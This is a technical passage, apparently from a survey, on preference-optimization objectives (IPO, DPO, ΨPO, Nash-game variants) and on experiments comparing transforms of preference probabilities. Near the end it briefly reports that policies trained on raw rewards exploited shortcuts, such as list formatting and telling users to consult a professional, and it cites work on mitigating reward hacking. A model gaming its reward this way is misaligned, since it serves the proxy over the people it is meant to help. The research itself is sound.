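Estimating win rates from labels assumes that every response is compared with responses drawn from the same distribution µ. Chen and colleagues state this as a condition of their closed form for IPO, which requires the pair (y, y′) to appear with probability µ(y)µ(y′).

On a dataset that breaks this condition, minimizing the loss still fits the gaps h(y, y′) to (p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)/τ by least squares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The win rates determine the solution when these weights are products µ(y)µ(y′), but not in general.

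In the earlier cycle, C beats D, D beats E and E beats C, each with probability 0.9. If the dataset never compares C with E, IPO sets the other two gaps to 0.4/τ each. At τ = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of C over E by about 3,000, although 90% of raters prefer E. This is the ΨPO optimum when µ always draws D, though nobody chose that µ. DPO also raised the odds of C over E on these data, so replacing the logistic loss with the squared loss does not prevent this error.

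The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 datasets described earlier violate the condition, as does any dataset in which the developer samples several responses and keeps only the best and the worst. With one pair per prompt, the effect is hard to detect because each response is compared with only one other.

### Three responses and three comparisons

Azar and colleagues illustrate the IPO loss with three responses, a, b and c, and one label for each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The reference policy is uniform. The loss is

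(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) − 1/(2τ))² + (ℓ(b) − ℓ(c) − 1/(2τ))² + (ℓ(a) − ℓ(c) − 1/(2τ))².

No policy can bring all three terms to zero, since the third gap is the sum of the other two. The minimum is at 1/(3τ), 0 and −1/(3τ) for a, b and c, up to a common constant. The gap between a and c is 2/(3τ), which is above the target, so that term acts to reduce it. The closed form gives the same answer, because the win rates under a uniform µ are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6.

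| τ | IPO: a | b | c | DPO, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% | a: 100% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% | a: 100% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% | a: 100% |

The DPO loss on these data has no finite optimum. Widening all three gaps always lowers it, whatever the value of τ.

Azar and colleagues trained both losses for 18,000 steps with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. They used a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. At every τ they report, DPO converged to always producing a, while IPO stayed close to the uniform policy when τ was large. The confidence intervals were too narrow to see in the plots. These results agree with the algebra. Adam helps DPO reach the extreme because the rescaling partly offsets DPO's shrinking gradients. The runs test only whether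 the two losses behave as derived when each pair has a single label, with no language model and no disagreement among raters.

### Responses that the data leave out

In a further experiment, Azar and colleagues report that DPO sets the probability of c, a response that never wins, to zero at every τ, whereas IPO lowers it gradually as τ falls. But the dataset printed in both versions of the paper contains only two comparisons, a over b and b over a, neither of which involves c.

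With this dataset, the DPO and IPO losses both depend only on the gap between the scores of a and b, and both are lowest when that gap is zero. Neither loss has a gradient for the score of c. A policy that starts uniform should therefore stay uniform under either loss, apart from sampling noise, so the printed dataset cannot produce the reported result.

Adding one comparison, b over c, would produce the claimed result. DPO would then drive the probability of c to zero and split the rest evenly between a and b. IPO would give c 32% at τ = 10, 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1. The claim is therefore correct for a response that has lost every recorded comparison but not for one that was never compared, and a misprint is the most likely explanation.

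The IPO loss does not determine how much probability a policy gives to a response that was never compared. An appendix to the paper shows that if µ never draws c, every policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of a and b minimizes the loss. With the two printed comparisons, a policy that produces c 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly between a and b has the same IPO loss as the uniform policy, although its KL divergence from πref is about 1.04. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that pairwise losses constrain only ratios, so the KL penalty in the objective may have no effect in training. They add a separate penalty computed on responses sampled from πref.

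The objection is right about the loss, but how much it matters depends on where training starts and how the model generalizes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that, near πref, losses such as DPO's and IPO's penalize the squared log-ratio gap on pairs from the dataset, while the gradient of the KL divergence corresponds to the same squared penalty on responses from the current policy. In their summarization runs, the two penalties rose together under strong regularization but diverged under weak regularization, once the policy had moved far from πref.

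In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) bound the distance between the learned policy and the best policy the loss can identify. The bound requires the dataset to cover the responses this best policy would produce.

### Fitting preference probabilities first

For a Ψ that labels cannot estimate directly, a developer can first learn the preference probabilities. The procedure has three stages:

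1. Train a classifier on the recorded comparisons to predict p(y ≻ y′) from the prompt and both responses. It should not compute a difference of scores, since that would impose the Bradley–Terry model. The general preference model, which represents each response as a vector, is one option.
2. For each response y that the policy generates, draw several opponents from µ, apply Ψ to each predicted probability, and average the results.
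3. Use this average as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty.

Azar and colleagues mention this method for the case where Ψ is the identity and the reward is the win rate. They don't pursue it because both estimating the rewards and running reinforcement learning can take a lot of resources. It also reintroduces an approximation they wanted to avoid, since the classifier has to judge responses unlike those in its training data.

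Some transforms allow a shortcut that avoids reinforcement learning. If Ψ(p) + Ψ(1−p) is the same for every p, as it is for the logit, the smoothed logit and the step, the argument behind Proposition 3 still works with Ψ(p) in place of the label. The developer can draw pairs from µ, predict p for each, and fit h(y, y′) to Ψ(p)/τ, up to a constant, by least squares. The logarithm does not satisfy this condition. When each pair enters in both orders, the same regression fits h to [log p − log(1−p)]/(2τ), which gives the logit's policy with τ doubled. To obtain the logarithm's own policy, the regression has to use the difference between two averaged rewards, as in the first squared loss above.

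### Plug-in bias

Replacing p with a prediction p̂ introduces errors that depend on Ψ. Even if p̂ is correct on average, Ψ(p̂) generally is not. This is plug-in bias, and for small errors it is approximately

½ Ψ″(p) × (variance of p̂).

The identity has no curvature, so its bias from this source is zero. The curvature of the logit is (2p−1)/(p²(1−p)²), which grows rapidly in magnitude as p approaches 0 or 1. If a classifier's estimates of p are half a percentage point too high and too low equally often, the errors average out under the identity but can bias the logit, especially when p is near 0 or 1.

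| True p | Logit at p − 0.005 | Logit at p | Logit at p + 0.005 | Plug-in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.405 | 0.426 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9 | 2.143 | 2.197 | 2.254 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 4.185 | 4.595 | 5.293 | 0.144 |

The bias pushes preferences away from 1/2, so noise in the classifier makes strong preferences look stronger. Individual errors are larger than this bias. With a fixed opponent and τ = 0.4, estimating p as 0.995 when it is 0.99 multiplies the odds of the response by 5.7. Under the identity with τ = 0.1, the matched value, the same error multiplies them by 1.05.

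*Unified Sample-Optimal Property Estimation in Near-Linear Time* (2019) constructs estimators with near-optimal bias for functions of a single unknown probability. The results depend on how smooth the function is and assume that it is bounded and continuous. The clipped and smoothed logits meet these conditions, but the logit, which is unbounded, and the step, which jumps at 1/2, do not.

Another remedy uses labels to correct the classifier. The estimator that Frauen and colleagues propose for leaderboards adds to each prediction the difference between the observed label and p̂, multiplied by the slope of the transform and divided by the probability that the pair was labeled. If every pair is labeled, a single term becomes

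Ψ(p̂) + Ψ′(p̂)(I − p̂).

They tested the correction on simulated comparisons with known answers, running each setting 100 times. The next table gives the error of the estimated scores and how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values.

| Score and sample size | Plug-in error | Corrected error | Plug-in coverage | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
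| Win rate, 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 15% | 97% |
| Log-odds, 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Log-odds, 3,000 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 5% | 90% |

The errors for win rates and log-odds are on different scales, so they can be compared meaningfully only within a row. The poor plug-in results for the win rate show that a linear transform does not remove every bias. Machine-learning classifiers often make systematic errors in p̂ itself, which carry over to any Ψ.

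The correction is better suited to an average over many prompts than to the reward for a single response. If p = 0.99 and p̂ = 0.995, the correction moves the estimated logit on average from 5.29 to 4.29, closer to the true value of 4.60. For any one comparison, however, it adds about 1 if the rater agrees and subtracts about 200 if the rater disagrees. This noise averages out over thousands of comparisons, as on a leaderboard, but it overwhelms the reward for an individual response. The policy also generates new responses during reinforcement learning, and the correction cannot be computed for these because they have no labels.

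### Choosing a loss is a different choice

DPO and IPO differ in the shape of their loss as well as in their Ψ, and it is tempting to treat the two choices as one. Tang and colleagues define generalized preference optimization (GPO) as minimizing the average of

f(β h(y⁺, y⁻))

over recorded comparisons, where f is a convex function that decreases at zero. The logistic function log(1 + e^(−v)) gives DPO, the hinge max(0, 1 − v) gives SLiC, and (v − 1)² gives IPO, with β equal to twice the τ of Azar and colleagues. Tang and colleagues also prove that the GPO optimum is the policy RLHF would reach with a reward model trained on the same loss. Choosing f therefore means choosing how to fit one score per response to the labels.

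For a single pair, the value of v that minimizes p f(v) + (1−p) f(−v) is a function of p that depends on the loss f. Agarwal and colleagues give 2p − 1 for the squared loss and logit(p) for the logistic loss. For the hinge loss, it is a step function, equal to 1 when p is above 1/2 and −1 when p is below. If one policy can attain these values for every pair at once, training with f gives the same optimum as ΨPO with the corresponding function and a suitable τ. Agarwal and colleagues assume that such a policy exists, and call this assumption realizability. For the logistic loss, it requires the Bradley–Terry model.

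Otherwise, the scores cannot fit every pair exactly, and f determines the compromise. The squared loss averages over opponents, so with independent draws from µ it gives win rates for any preferences. Most losses do not have this property. For example, the exponential loss e^(−v) is minimised at half the logit for each pair, and the logistic loss at the logit itself. Although these differ only in scale, the two losses give different scores in the altered example, where p(C ≻ E) is 0.9 and the Bradley–Terry model fails. The table doubles the exponential scores to put them on the log-odds scale.

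| Method | C over D | D over E | C over E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (DPO) | 0.62 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| Exponential loss | 0.66 | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| ΨPO with the logit | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.88 |

The loss also determines what happens after the policy has fitted a label. Tang and colleagues classify losses by their behavior at large gaps. Logistic and exponential losses keep falling, so with unanimous labels the gap widens indefinitely, though ever more slowly. The hinge loss becomes flat once the gap reaches 1/β, so training stops widening it. The squared loss rises again at large gaps, so training narrows them. A developer worried about near-certain labels can therefore change how the loss behaves at large gaps without adopting the win rate as the goal.

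The guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues weakens as the loss flattens near its minimum. The squared loss has constant curvature, but the curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at an implied preference of 1/2 to about 0.01 at 0.99. Where the curvature is low, a policy's logistic loss can be close to the minimum even though its log-odds are far off. This is a statistical reason to prefer the squared loss, whether or not the win rate is the right thing to maximize.

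## Choosing Ψ when the opponent is also optimized

Against a fixed µ, a policy can earn a high reward by beating common opponents while still losing to a response that µ rarely draws. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, point out that IPO therefore guarantees nothing against stronger policies. The alternative is to let the opponent choose its best reply. Training then looks for the policy π that does best in the worst case:

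maximize over π the minimum over π′ of E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))], with y from π and y′ from π′.

When Ψ is the identity, this is Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Shi and colleagues allow any Ψ and ask which choices give sensible results. Their version has no KL penalty.

A solution is the first player's policy in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. When Ψ is the identity, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Voting theorists call this policy a maximal lottery, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains.

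*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that planning for a worst-case opponent may be too pessimistic for fine-tuning. The guarantee is most useful when a developer can't predict which answers the model will have to beat. If µ already describes those answers well, the game trades some win rate against them for protection against others.

### When one response beats all others

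A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. Assuming that no two responses tie, Shi and colleagues prove that the game always has the Condorcet winner as its only solution, whenever one exists, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

This is sufficient because the first player gets at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent by always producing the Condorcet winner, and if the opponent always produces it, every other policy gets less than Ψ(1/2).

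In ΨPO, Ψ is nondecreasing, so the first half of the condition always holds. The second half excludes only transforms that are flat just below 1/2, such as a step at 0.6. The identity, the logarithm and the step at 1/2 satisfy the condition, and so does the logit as long as no preference probability is 0 or 1.

In the earlier example of H, J and K, H is the Condorcet winner with 51% majorities, but the identity, the logarithm and the logit all rank J first against a uniform µ. In the game, all three always produce H. But if two raters in a hundred switch from H to J, J replaces H, just as it does with the step against a fixed µ.

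Shi and colleagues conclude that a learned preference model can get the probabilities wrong and the game will still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided the model puts each probability on the correct side of 1/2 and gives identical responses exactly 1/2. This makes errors less of a concern when majorities are clear, but a small error can change the result when a majority is as thin as H's.

The two approaches often agree. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports that the response with the highest win rate was also the Condorcet winner in 73.8% of 64-response samples.

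### When majorities form a cycle

Without a Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response, so a policy that always gives the same answer is easy to beat. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2 and meets the condition above, every solution mixes several responses in such cases if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t.

Under this condition, the first player can copy the opponent's policy and get at least Ψ(1/2) on average. The player cannot guarantee that much with a single response, because the opponent can choose one that beats it.

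The Smith set is the smallest nonempty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set by a majority. To keep every solution inside it, a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2 must satisfy the same condition with equality:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The equality makes the game symmetric, so that neither player has an advantage.

| Ψ | Always chooses a Condorcet winner | Always mixes when there is none | Always stays inside the Smith set |
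|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logarithm | Yes | No | No |
| Step at 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The step function is discontinuous at 1/2, so Shi and colleagues prove its two properties separately. The clipped and smoothed logits are symmetric and pass all three tests.

The logarithm fails because log t + log(1−t) is below 2 log(1/2) everywhere except at t = 1/2. Shi and colleagues' proof uses a game with four responses. If the first three form a cycle in which each win has probability 0.9, and each of them beats the fourth with probability 0.6, the logarithm's only solution is to always produce the fourth response, even though it loses to all the others. The fourth response guarantees a payoff of at least log 0.4, or about −0.92. Against an opponent that mixes the first three equally, each of those three has an expected payoff of (log 0.5 + log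 0.9 + log 0.1)/3, or about −1.03, because log 0.1 is much further below log 0.5 than log 0.9 is above it.

Mixing alone does not keep a policy inside the Smith set. For example, the transform −log(1−t) satisfies the inequality but not the equality. If there are two such cycles, and every response in the upper one beats every response in the lower one with probability 0.6, this transform has a solution that produces responses from the lower cycle 18% of the time.

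The symmetry condition also applies to the preference model. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use do not guarantee that their predictions for (y, y′) and (y′, y) sum to 1, so even the identity Ψ may lead outside the Smith set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that classifiers that read both responses in sequence remain sensitive to their order even after training on shuffled pairs. Their general preference model is symmetric by construction. A developer can make an ordinary classifier symmetric by averaging its prediction for (y, y′) with 1 minus its prediction for (y′, y).

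### A three-response cycle

Suppose that response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.9, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.6, and response 3 beats response 1 with probability 0.6. All three are in the Smith set. For a symmetric Ψ, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to Ψ(p) − Ψ(1/2), where p > 1/2 is the probability that one of the other two responses beats the other. When Ψ is the identity, these values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 for responses 1, 2 and 3, so response 3 gets two thirds of the probability.

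| Ψ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Lowest win rate against any opponent | Ranked first under a uniform µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 50% | Response 1 |
| Logit | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 48% | Response 1 |
| Logarithm | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 49% | Response 1 |
| Step at 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 40% | Three-way tie |

Against a uniform µ, response 1 has the highest win rate at 0.60, followed by response 3 at 0.50 and response 2 at 0.40. Response 1 leads because it beats response 2 by a wide margin. An opponent that can choose its response will play response 3 against response 1, so the equilibrium policy can't rely on that win.

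In the game, the properties in the earlier table depend only on symmetry and on which side of 1/2 each preference falls. Against a fixed opponent, the curvature of Ψ can change which response wins even when every majority preference stays the same, as in the earlier example where the identity and the logit favored different responses.

The curvature of Ψ still affects how the policy mixes responses in the game. If p(1 ≻ 2) rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the probability of response 3 rises from 0.67 to 0.71 with the identity as Ψ and from 0.73 to 0.89 with the logit. At p(1 ≻ 2) = 1, the logit game has no solution. The policy does better the closer it gets to always producing response 3, but if it reaches that point, the opponent can win with response 2.

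With more responses, the shape of Ψ can also determine which of them the policy produces. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) studies the same game for elections, with transforms that are odd functions of the vote margin. It cites an example in which the step and identity transforms give solutions with no candidate in common, but reports only a handful of such cases in millions of simulated elections.

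The step also loses information by ignoring the size of a majority. Of 100 voters, 49 rank the candidates c, a, b, another 48 rank them a, b, c, and the last 3 rank them b, c, a. The majorities form a cycle, so the step elects b with probability 1/3, although 97 voters prefer a to b. The identity elects b with probability 0.04, and the logit would elect b with probability 0.02.

In their analysis, the identity is also the only transform whose solutions are always Pareto efficient, meaning that no other lottery is better for some voters and worse for none. The theorem covers transforms of the raw vote margin, so it does not directly settle the case of the logit, which depends on vote shares. The practical difference may be small, since the simulations produced no violations of Pareto efficiency even for the step transform.

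### Matching a target distribution

A policy that always produces the Condorcet winner ignores the minority even when the vote is 51 to 49. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that aims for preference matching instead produces each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two responses, if 80% of people prefer one, the policy produces it 80% of the time.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ makes the target π* the game's only solution for every π* that gives all responses positive probability. They assume that the payoff for meeting an identical response is a constant, and that the payoff for y against y′ is a smooth function f of π*(y)/π*(y′). Neither the constant nor f may depend on π* or on n, the number of possible responses. Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio equals the odds p/(1−p), so choosing f amounts to choosing Ψ.

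The proof starts from the fact that if π* is the only solution, it must give the opponent the same result whichever response the opponent picks. Shi and colleagues shift a little probability from one response to another and compare how the opponent's results change. Only functions of the form f(x) = a/x + b can keep the results equal for every target. The constants must then depend on n, unless the payoffs are all the same, in which case every policy is a solution.

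A simpler argument works for the ΨPO family and does not require Ψ to be smooth. Under Bradley–Terry, always producing the highest-scoring response is a solution for every nondecreasing Ψ. A target that gives other responses positive probability therefore cannot be the only solution.

Allowing the payoffs to depend on n, the number of possible responses, removes the obstacle. Shi and colleagues set the payoff to n − 1 for identical responses and −π*(y′)/π*(y) for different ones. With two responses and a target of 80% and 20%, the first response earns 1 against itself and −0.25 against the second, while the second earns −4 against the first and 1 against itself. The target policy's average payoff is then zero against either response. For a language model, however, n is extremely large and usually unknown.

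*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites the theorem as a limitation of game-theoretic alignment. But the theorem applies only to the game without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty can make matching possible.

### Adding the KL penalty

With a KL penalty on each player, the game under the identity has a unique equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the condition it satisfies, which for any symmetric Ψ becomes

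π(y) = πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z, with g(y) the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ drawn from π.

This is the earlier closed form with µ replaced by the policy π. Because π appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation numerically or approach the solution through training. In the three-response cycle, with Ψ as the identity, a uniform πref and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are 39%, 13% and 48%. The optimum against a fixed uniform µ is 67%, 9% and 24%.

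If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ is the logit, the optimum is the same for any opponent, so the equilibrium is the ordinary RLHF optimum. With a uniform πref and τ = 1, that optimum is the preference-matching policy.

The penalty also weakens the guarantees. Every response that πref produces keeps some probability, and a Condorcet winner may not be the most likely response. For H, J and K with a uniform πref, the identity at τ = 0.1 gives J 50% and the Condorcet winner H only 46%. At τ = 0.01, H gets 73%. Shi and colleagues leave the regularized game to future work, so the conditions in their theorems do not apply to the policies that training with a KL penalty aims for.

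Online IPO is one way to reach the regularized equilibrium when Ψ is the identity. The current policy generates both responses, a preference model labels them, and the usual IPO loss updates the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that the policy at which these updates stop is the Nash equilibrium. Online DPO generally stops at a different policy. When only two responses are possible, the two methods share a stopping point only if raters are evenly split between the responses. Under Bradley–Terry, the RLHF optimum is a stopping point of online DPO and also the regularized equilibrium when Ψ is the logit.

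Zhang and colleagues use the log-odds directly as the payoff in repeated self-play. They prove that if the log-odds are bounded and the policy can represent each update exactly, the average of the policies from T rounds approaches an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their preference model bounds the log-odds by giving every response vector unit length. The guarantee covers the average policy, but developers usually keep the last one. Cai and colleagues list newer self-play methods for which the final policy itself converges.

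## Comparing transforms on trained language models

A language model trained with a given Ψ may not reach the theoretical optimum. The preference probabilities are estimates, the model may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and training may stop early or go wrong. Experiments measure the combined effect of Ψ and these factors, so a result may not be due to Ψ alone.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

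Every run should use the same starting model, prompts, preference data, µ, estimate of the preference probabilities and training algorithm. τ is the exception because it has to suit the scale of each Ψ. Matching τ at p = 1/2 helps, but it is better to train each transform at several values of τ and compare policies with the same KL divergence from πref.

The measure of success can also favor one transform. If the same judge supplies the preference probabilities for training and the win rates for evaluation, with opponents drawn from µ both times, the identity's optimum has the highest win rate of any policy at its KL divergence. A policy with the same divergence and a higher win rate would have a higher objective. So if another transform achieves a higher win rate at that divergence, the identity's training must have fallen short of the optimum. A win for the identity is expected from the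 algebra, and doesn't show that win rate matters more than, say, the share of answers that almost every rater rejects. Testing whether the identity is the better choice requires a measure from outside the training objective.

### The logarithm, logit and identity under PPO

Zhang and Ranganath ran the most direct test of Ψ. They fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8b separately on the responses in OpenAssistant, which ranks several answers to each prompt, and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each fine-tuned model served as πref for its dataset and also generated the opponents.

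Because the true preference probabilities are unknown, Zhang and Ranganath trained another copy of Pythia to judge pairs of responses and treated its predictions as the truth for relabeling the data and for the final evaluation. The judge's choice matched the human preference 68.8% of the time. To simulate more opinionated raters, they multiplied the judge's log-odds by five, which turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.986. Many comparisons therefore fall in the range where the transforms differ most.

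They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using three transforms and τ of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The preference probabilities came from the judge, from a second classifier trained on the judge's labels, or from a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same labels. For each of the 72 settings, they measured the win rate over πref on 100 test prompts. The table gives the best win rate among the four values of τ, in percent, with the reported error in parentheses.

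| Dataset | Source of p | Logarithm | Logit | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Judge | 52.7 (0.3) | 55.1 (1.1) | 68.4 (0.9) |
| Anthropic | Classifier | 67.0 (0.8) | 69.2 (0.9) | 69.9 (1.0) |
| Anthropic | Reward model | 49.5 (0.6) | 70.5 (0.9) | 69.9 (1.0) |
| OpenAssistant | Judge | 60.2 (3.7) | 53.7 (2.9) | 66.7 (1.3) |
| OpenAssistant | Classifier | 62.0 (1.4) | 65.1 (1.2) | 64.9 (1.3) |
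| OpenAssistant | Reward model | 63.1 (3.5) | 66.7 (1.2) | 62.0 (3.6) |

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that no transform won systematically. At equal τ, the identity beat the logit in 14 of 24 settings. With the judge's own probabilities, the identity's best result is 13 points above the logit's on both datasets, but with the reward model the logit is ahead on both. Three of the identity's Anthropic results, two of them in this table, are all reported as 69.94 with an error of 0.99, which would be unlikely if they came from separate runs.

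Much of this variation comes from failures in training. πref has a 50% win rate against itself and a KL divergence of zero, so the optimal policy under the identity transform must win at least 50% of the time against πref. But on the Anthropic data with the judge's probabilities and τ = 1, the policy trained with the identity won only 45.1% (0.4) of the time. Across all 72 settings, 19 policies lost to the model they started from.

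Two runs with the same Ψ and the same target can differ by more than most pairs of transforms do, as an additional comparison shows. With the logit and a Bradley–Terry reward model, subtracting the reward of a randomly drawn opponent does not change the optimum. On the Anthropic data at τ = 0.001, the win rate was 51.8% with the subtraction and 70.5% without it. The random opponent adds noise to every reward, which may explain the difference. But on OpenAssistant at τ = 0.1, the win rate was 73.1% with the subtraction and 66.7% without it, and 73.1% is higher than any result in the main experiment.

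Training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these design choices did. A rank correlation test gave a p-value of 0.00008 for training loss, compared with 0.13 for τ and 0.97 for the source of p. Tests between pairs of transforms gave p-values from 0.54 to 0.87. Some relation between loss and win rate is expected, since the objective rewards winning. It is more surprising that the relation was visible even though losses for different transforms and values of τ have different scales.

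Each transform has only 24 results, and the tests pool them across datasets and sources of p, so they could easily miss a moderate difference, and their high p-values do not show that the transforms are equivalent. The experiment holds the data, µ, the source of p and the algorithm fixed, and its range of τ is wide enough to cover the fourfold difference in slope at most settings. But Zhang and Ranganath do not compare the policies at equal KL divergence, and many of the policies are far from their optima. The results give a developer using PPO reason to fix the training first, but little evidence about which optimum is better.

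### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues had compared the logarithm with the logit a year earlier, in 2024, and found a clear winner. Their log-sigmoid reward is ΨPO with the logarithm and a single reference response as the opponent, and their baseline, the raw Bradley–Terry reward, corresponds to the logit. They used PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, as the policy and a 220-million-parameter model for the rewards. They trained the reward models on half of the Anthropic data and used the other half for 20,000 steps of PPO. For each reward, they trained policies at many values of τ and compared them by KL divergence, which avoids having to match τ between the two rewards.

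A larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model, neither of which was used in training, judged the policies. At every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid policies won more often under both evaluators than the policies trained on raw rewards. The raw-reward policies also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a professional.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to errors in the reward model. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, the logit at τ = 1 favors the second by 10 to 1, and the logarithm by only 1.01 to 1. A small reward model is unlikely to distinguish such responses reliably, so with the logit, much of the allowed divergence comes from fitting noise. An accurate model of preferences would weaken this argument for the logarithm.

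The evaluation partly favored their method. For helpfulness, a response won if the larger reward model scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, the same threshold used as the reference reward in training. However, the results held at other thresholds, and the PaLM 2 evaluation compared responses with ordinary answers from the starting model.

The study also tested the transform for combining helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of two log-sigmoid rewards is the log-probability that a response is good on both, if the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best helpfulness weight found between 0.1 and 0.9. That weight was 0.6 for PPO and 0.5 for best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. A response counted as a success only if it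 exceeded the starting model's median on both qualities.

The log-sigmoid sum did better at every KL divergence under PPO and in best-of-k sampling with k up to 191. Best-of-k uses no gradient training, so optimization failures cannot explain that result. With one reward and a fixed reference, any increasing transform would select the same response, so the gain must come from how the transforms trade one quality against the other. With raw rewards, as in the earlier example with two qualities, a very high score on one quality can make up for a poor score on the other.

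The choice of opponent matters as much as the logarithm. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid with a constant reference reward of zero, the policy did worse than with raw rewards. Against an opponent far better than the policy's responses, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line and behaves like the logit. Against a very weak opponent, it is nearly flat, so better responses barely increase it. This may help explain why the logarithm did so poorly for Zhang and Ranganath, who drew opponents at random from the starting model. On the Anthropic data with a reward model, the policies they trained with the logarithm lost to πref at every τ, with win rates between 34% and 49%.

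*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) later kept the bound on high rewards but dropped the logarithm. Its method, Preference As Reward, subtracts the reward of a reference response, applies the sigmoid, and averages over several references. The result is the win rate according to a Bradley–Terry reward model, so the method amounts to ΨPO with the identity. The paper recommends the sigmoid because it is bounded and is steepest where a response ties with its reference. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid differ most for bad responses. If a response's reward is 5 below the reference's, raising it by 1 increases the log-sigmoid by 0.99 but the sigmoid by only 0.01.

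### Win rates against log-odds in self-play

Zhang and colleagues compared different choices of Ψ under the same loss. They started from self-play preference optimization (SPPO), in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt and a preference model compares them. Each response's win rate against the others determines how much its log-probability should change, and a squared loss fits the policy to these targets. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

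Their own method, general preference optimization (GPO), replaces the win rate with the average log-odds. Both methods use the current policy as the opponent, so they are closer to the game than to ΨPO with a fixed µ. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the abbreviation GPO for the unrelated framework of Tang and colleagues, but here it means the log-odds method.

The log-odds can come from a Bradley–Terry reward model or from the general preference model, which does not assume Bradley–Terry. In its simplest form, the general preference model places each response on a circle and makes the log-odds between two responses proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, in which each is preferred to the next with probability 0.85 if the constant of proportionality is 2. Using more circles allows more complicated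 preference patterns. The model needs to process each response only once, rather than once per pair.

The general preference model predicted every preference correctly on artificial cycles, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63% correctly. Zhang and colleagues built these cycles by switching criteria between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness, so the test shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences but doesn't measure how often raters have them. On RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary comparisons, the general preference model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% at 2 billion parameters. At 8 billion, they scored 91.9% and 90.6%.

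They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and GPO for three iterations each. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The starting model scored 23.1%.

| Preference model | SPPO, iteration 1 | GPO, iteration 1 | SPPO, iteration 3 | GPO, iteration 3 | Length, SPPO / GPO, iteration 3 |
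|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 32.0% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 2,136 / 2,151 |
| General, 2B | 30.9% | 35.3% | 36.1% | 37.7% | 2,498 / 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 32.2% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 40.4% | 1,948 / 1,969 |
| General, 8B | 33.5% | 36.0% | 39.5% | 39.0% | 2,385 / 3,249 |

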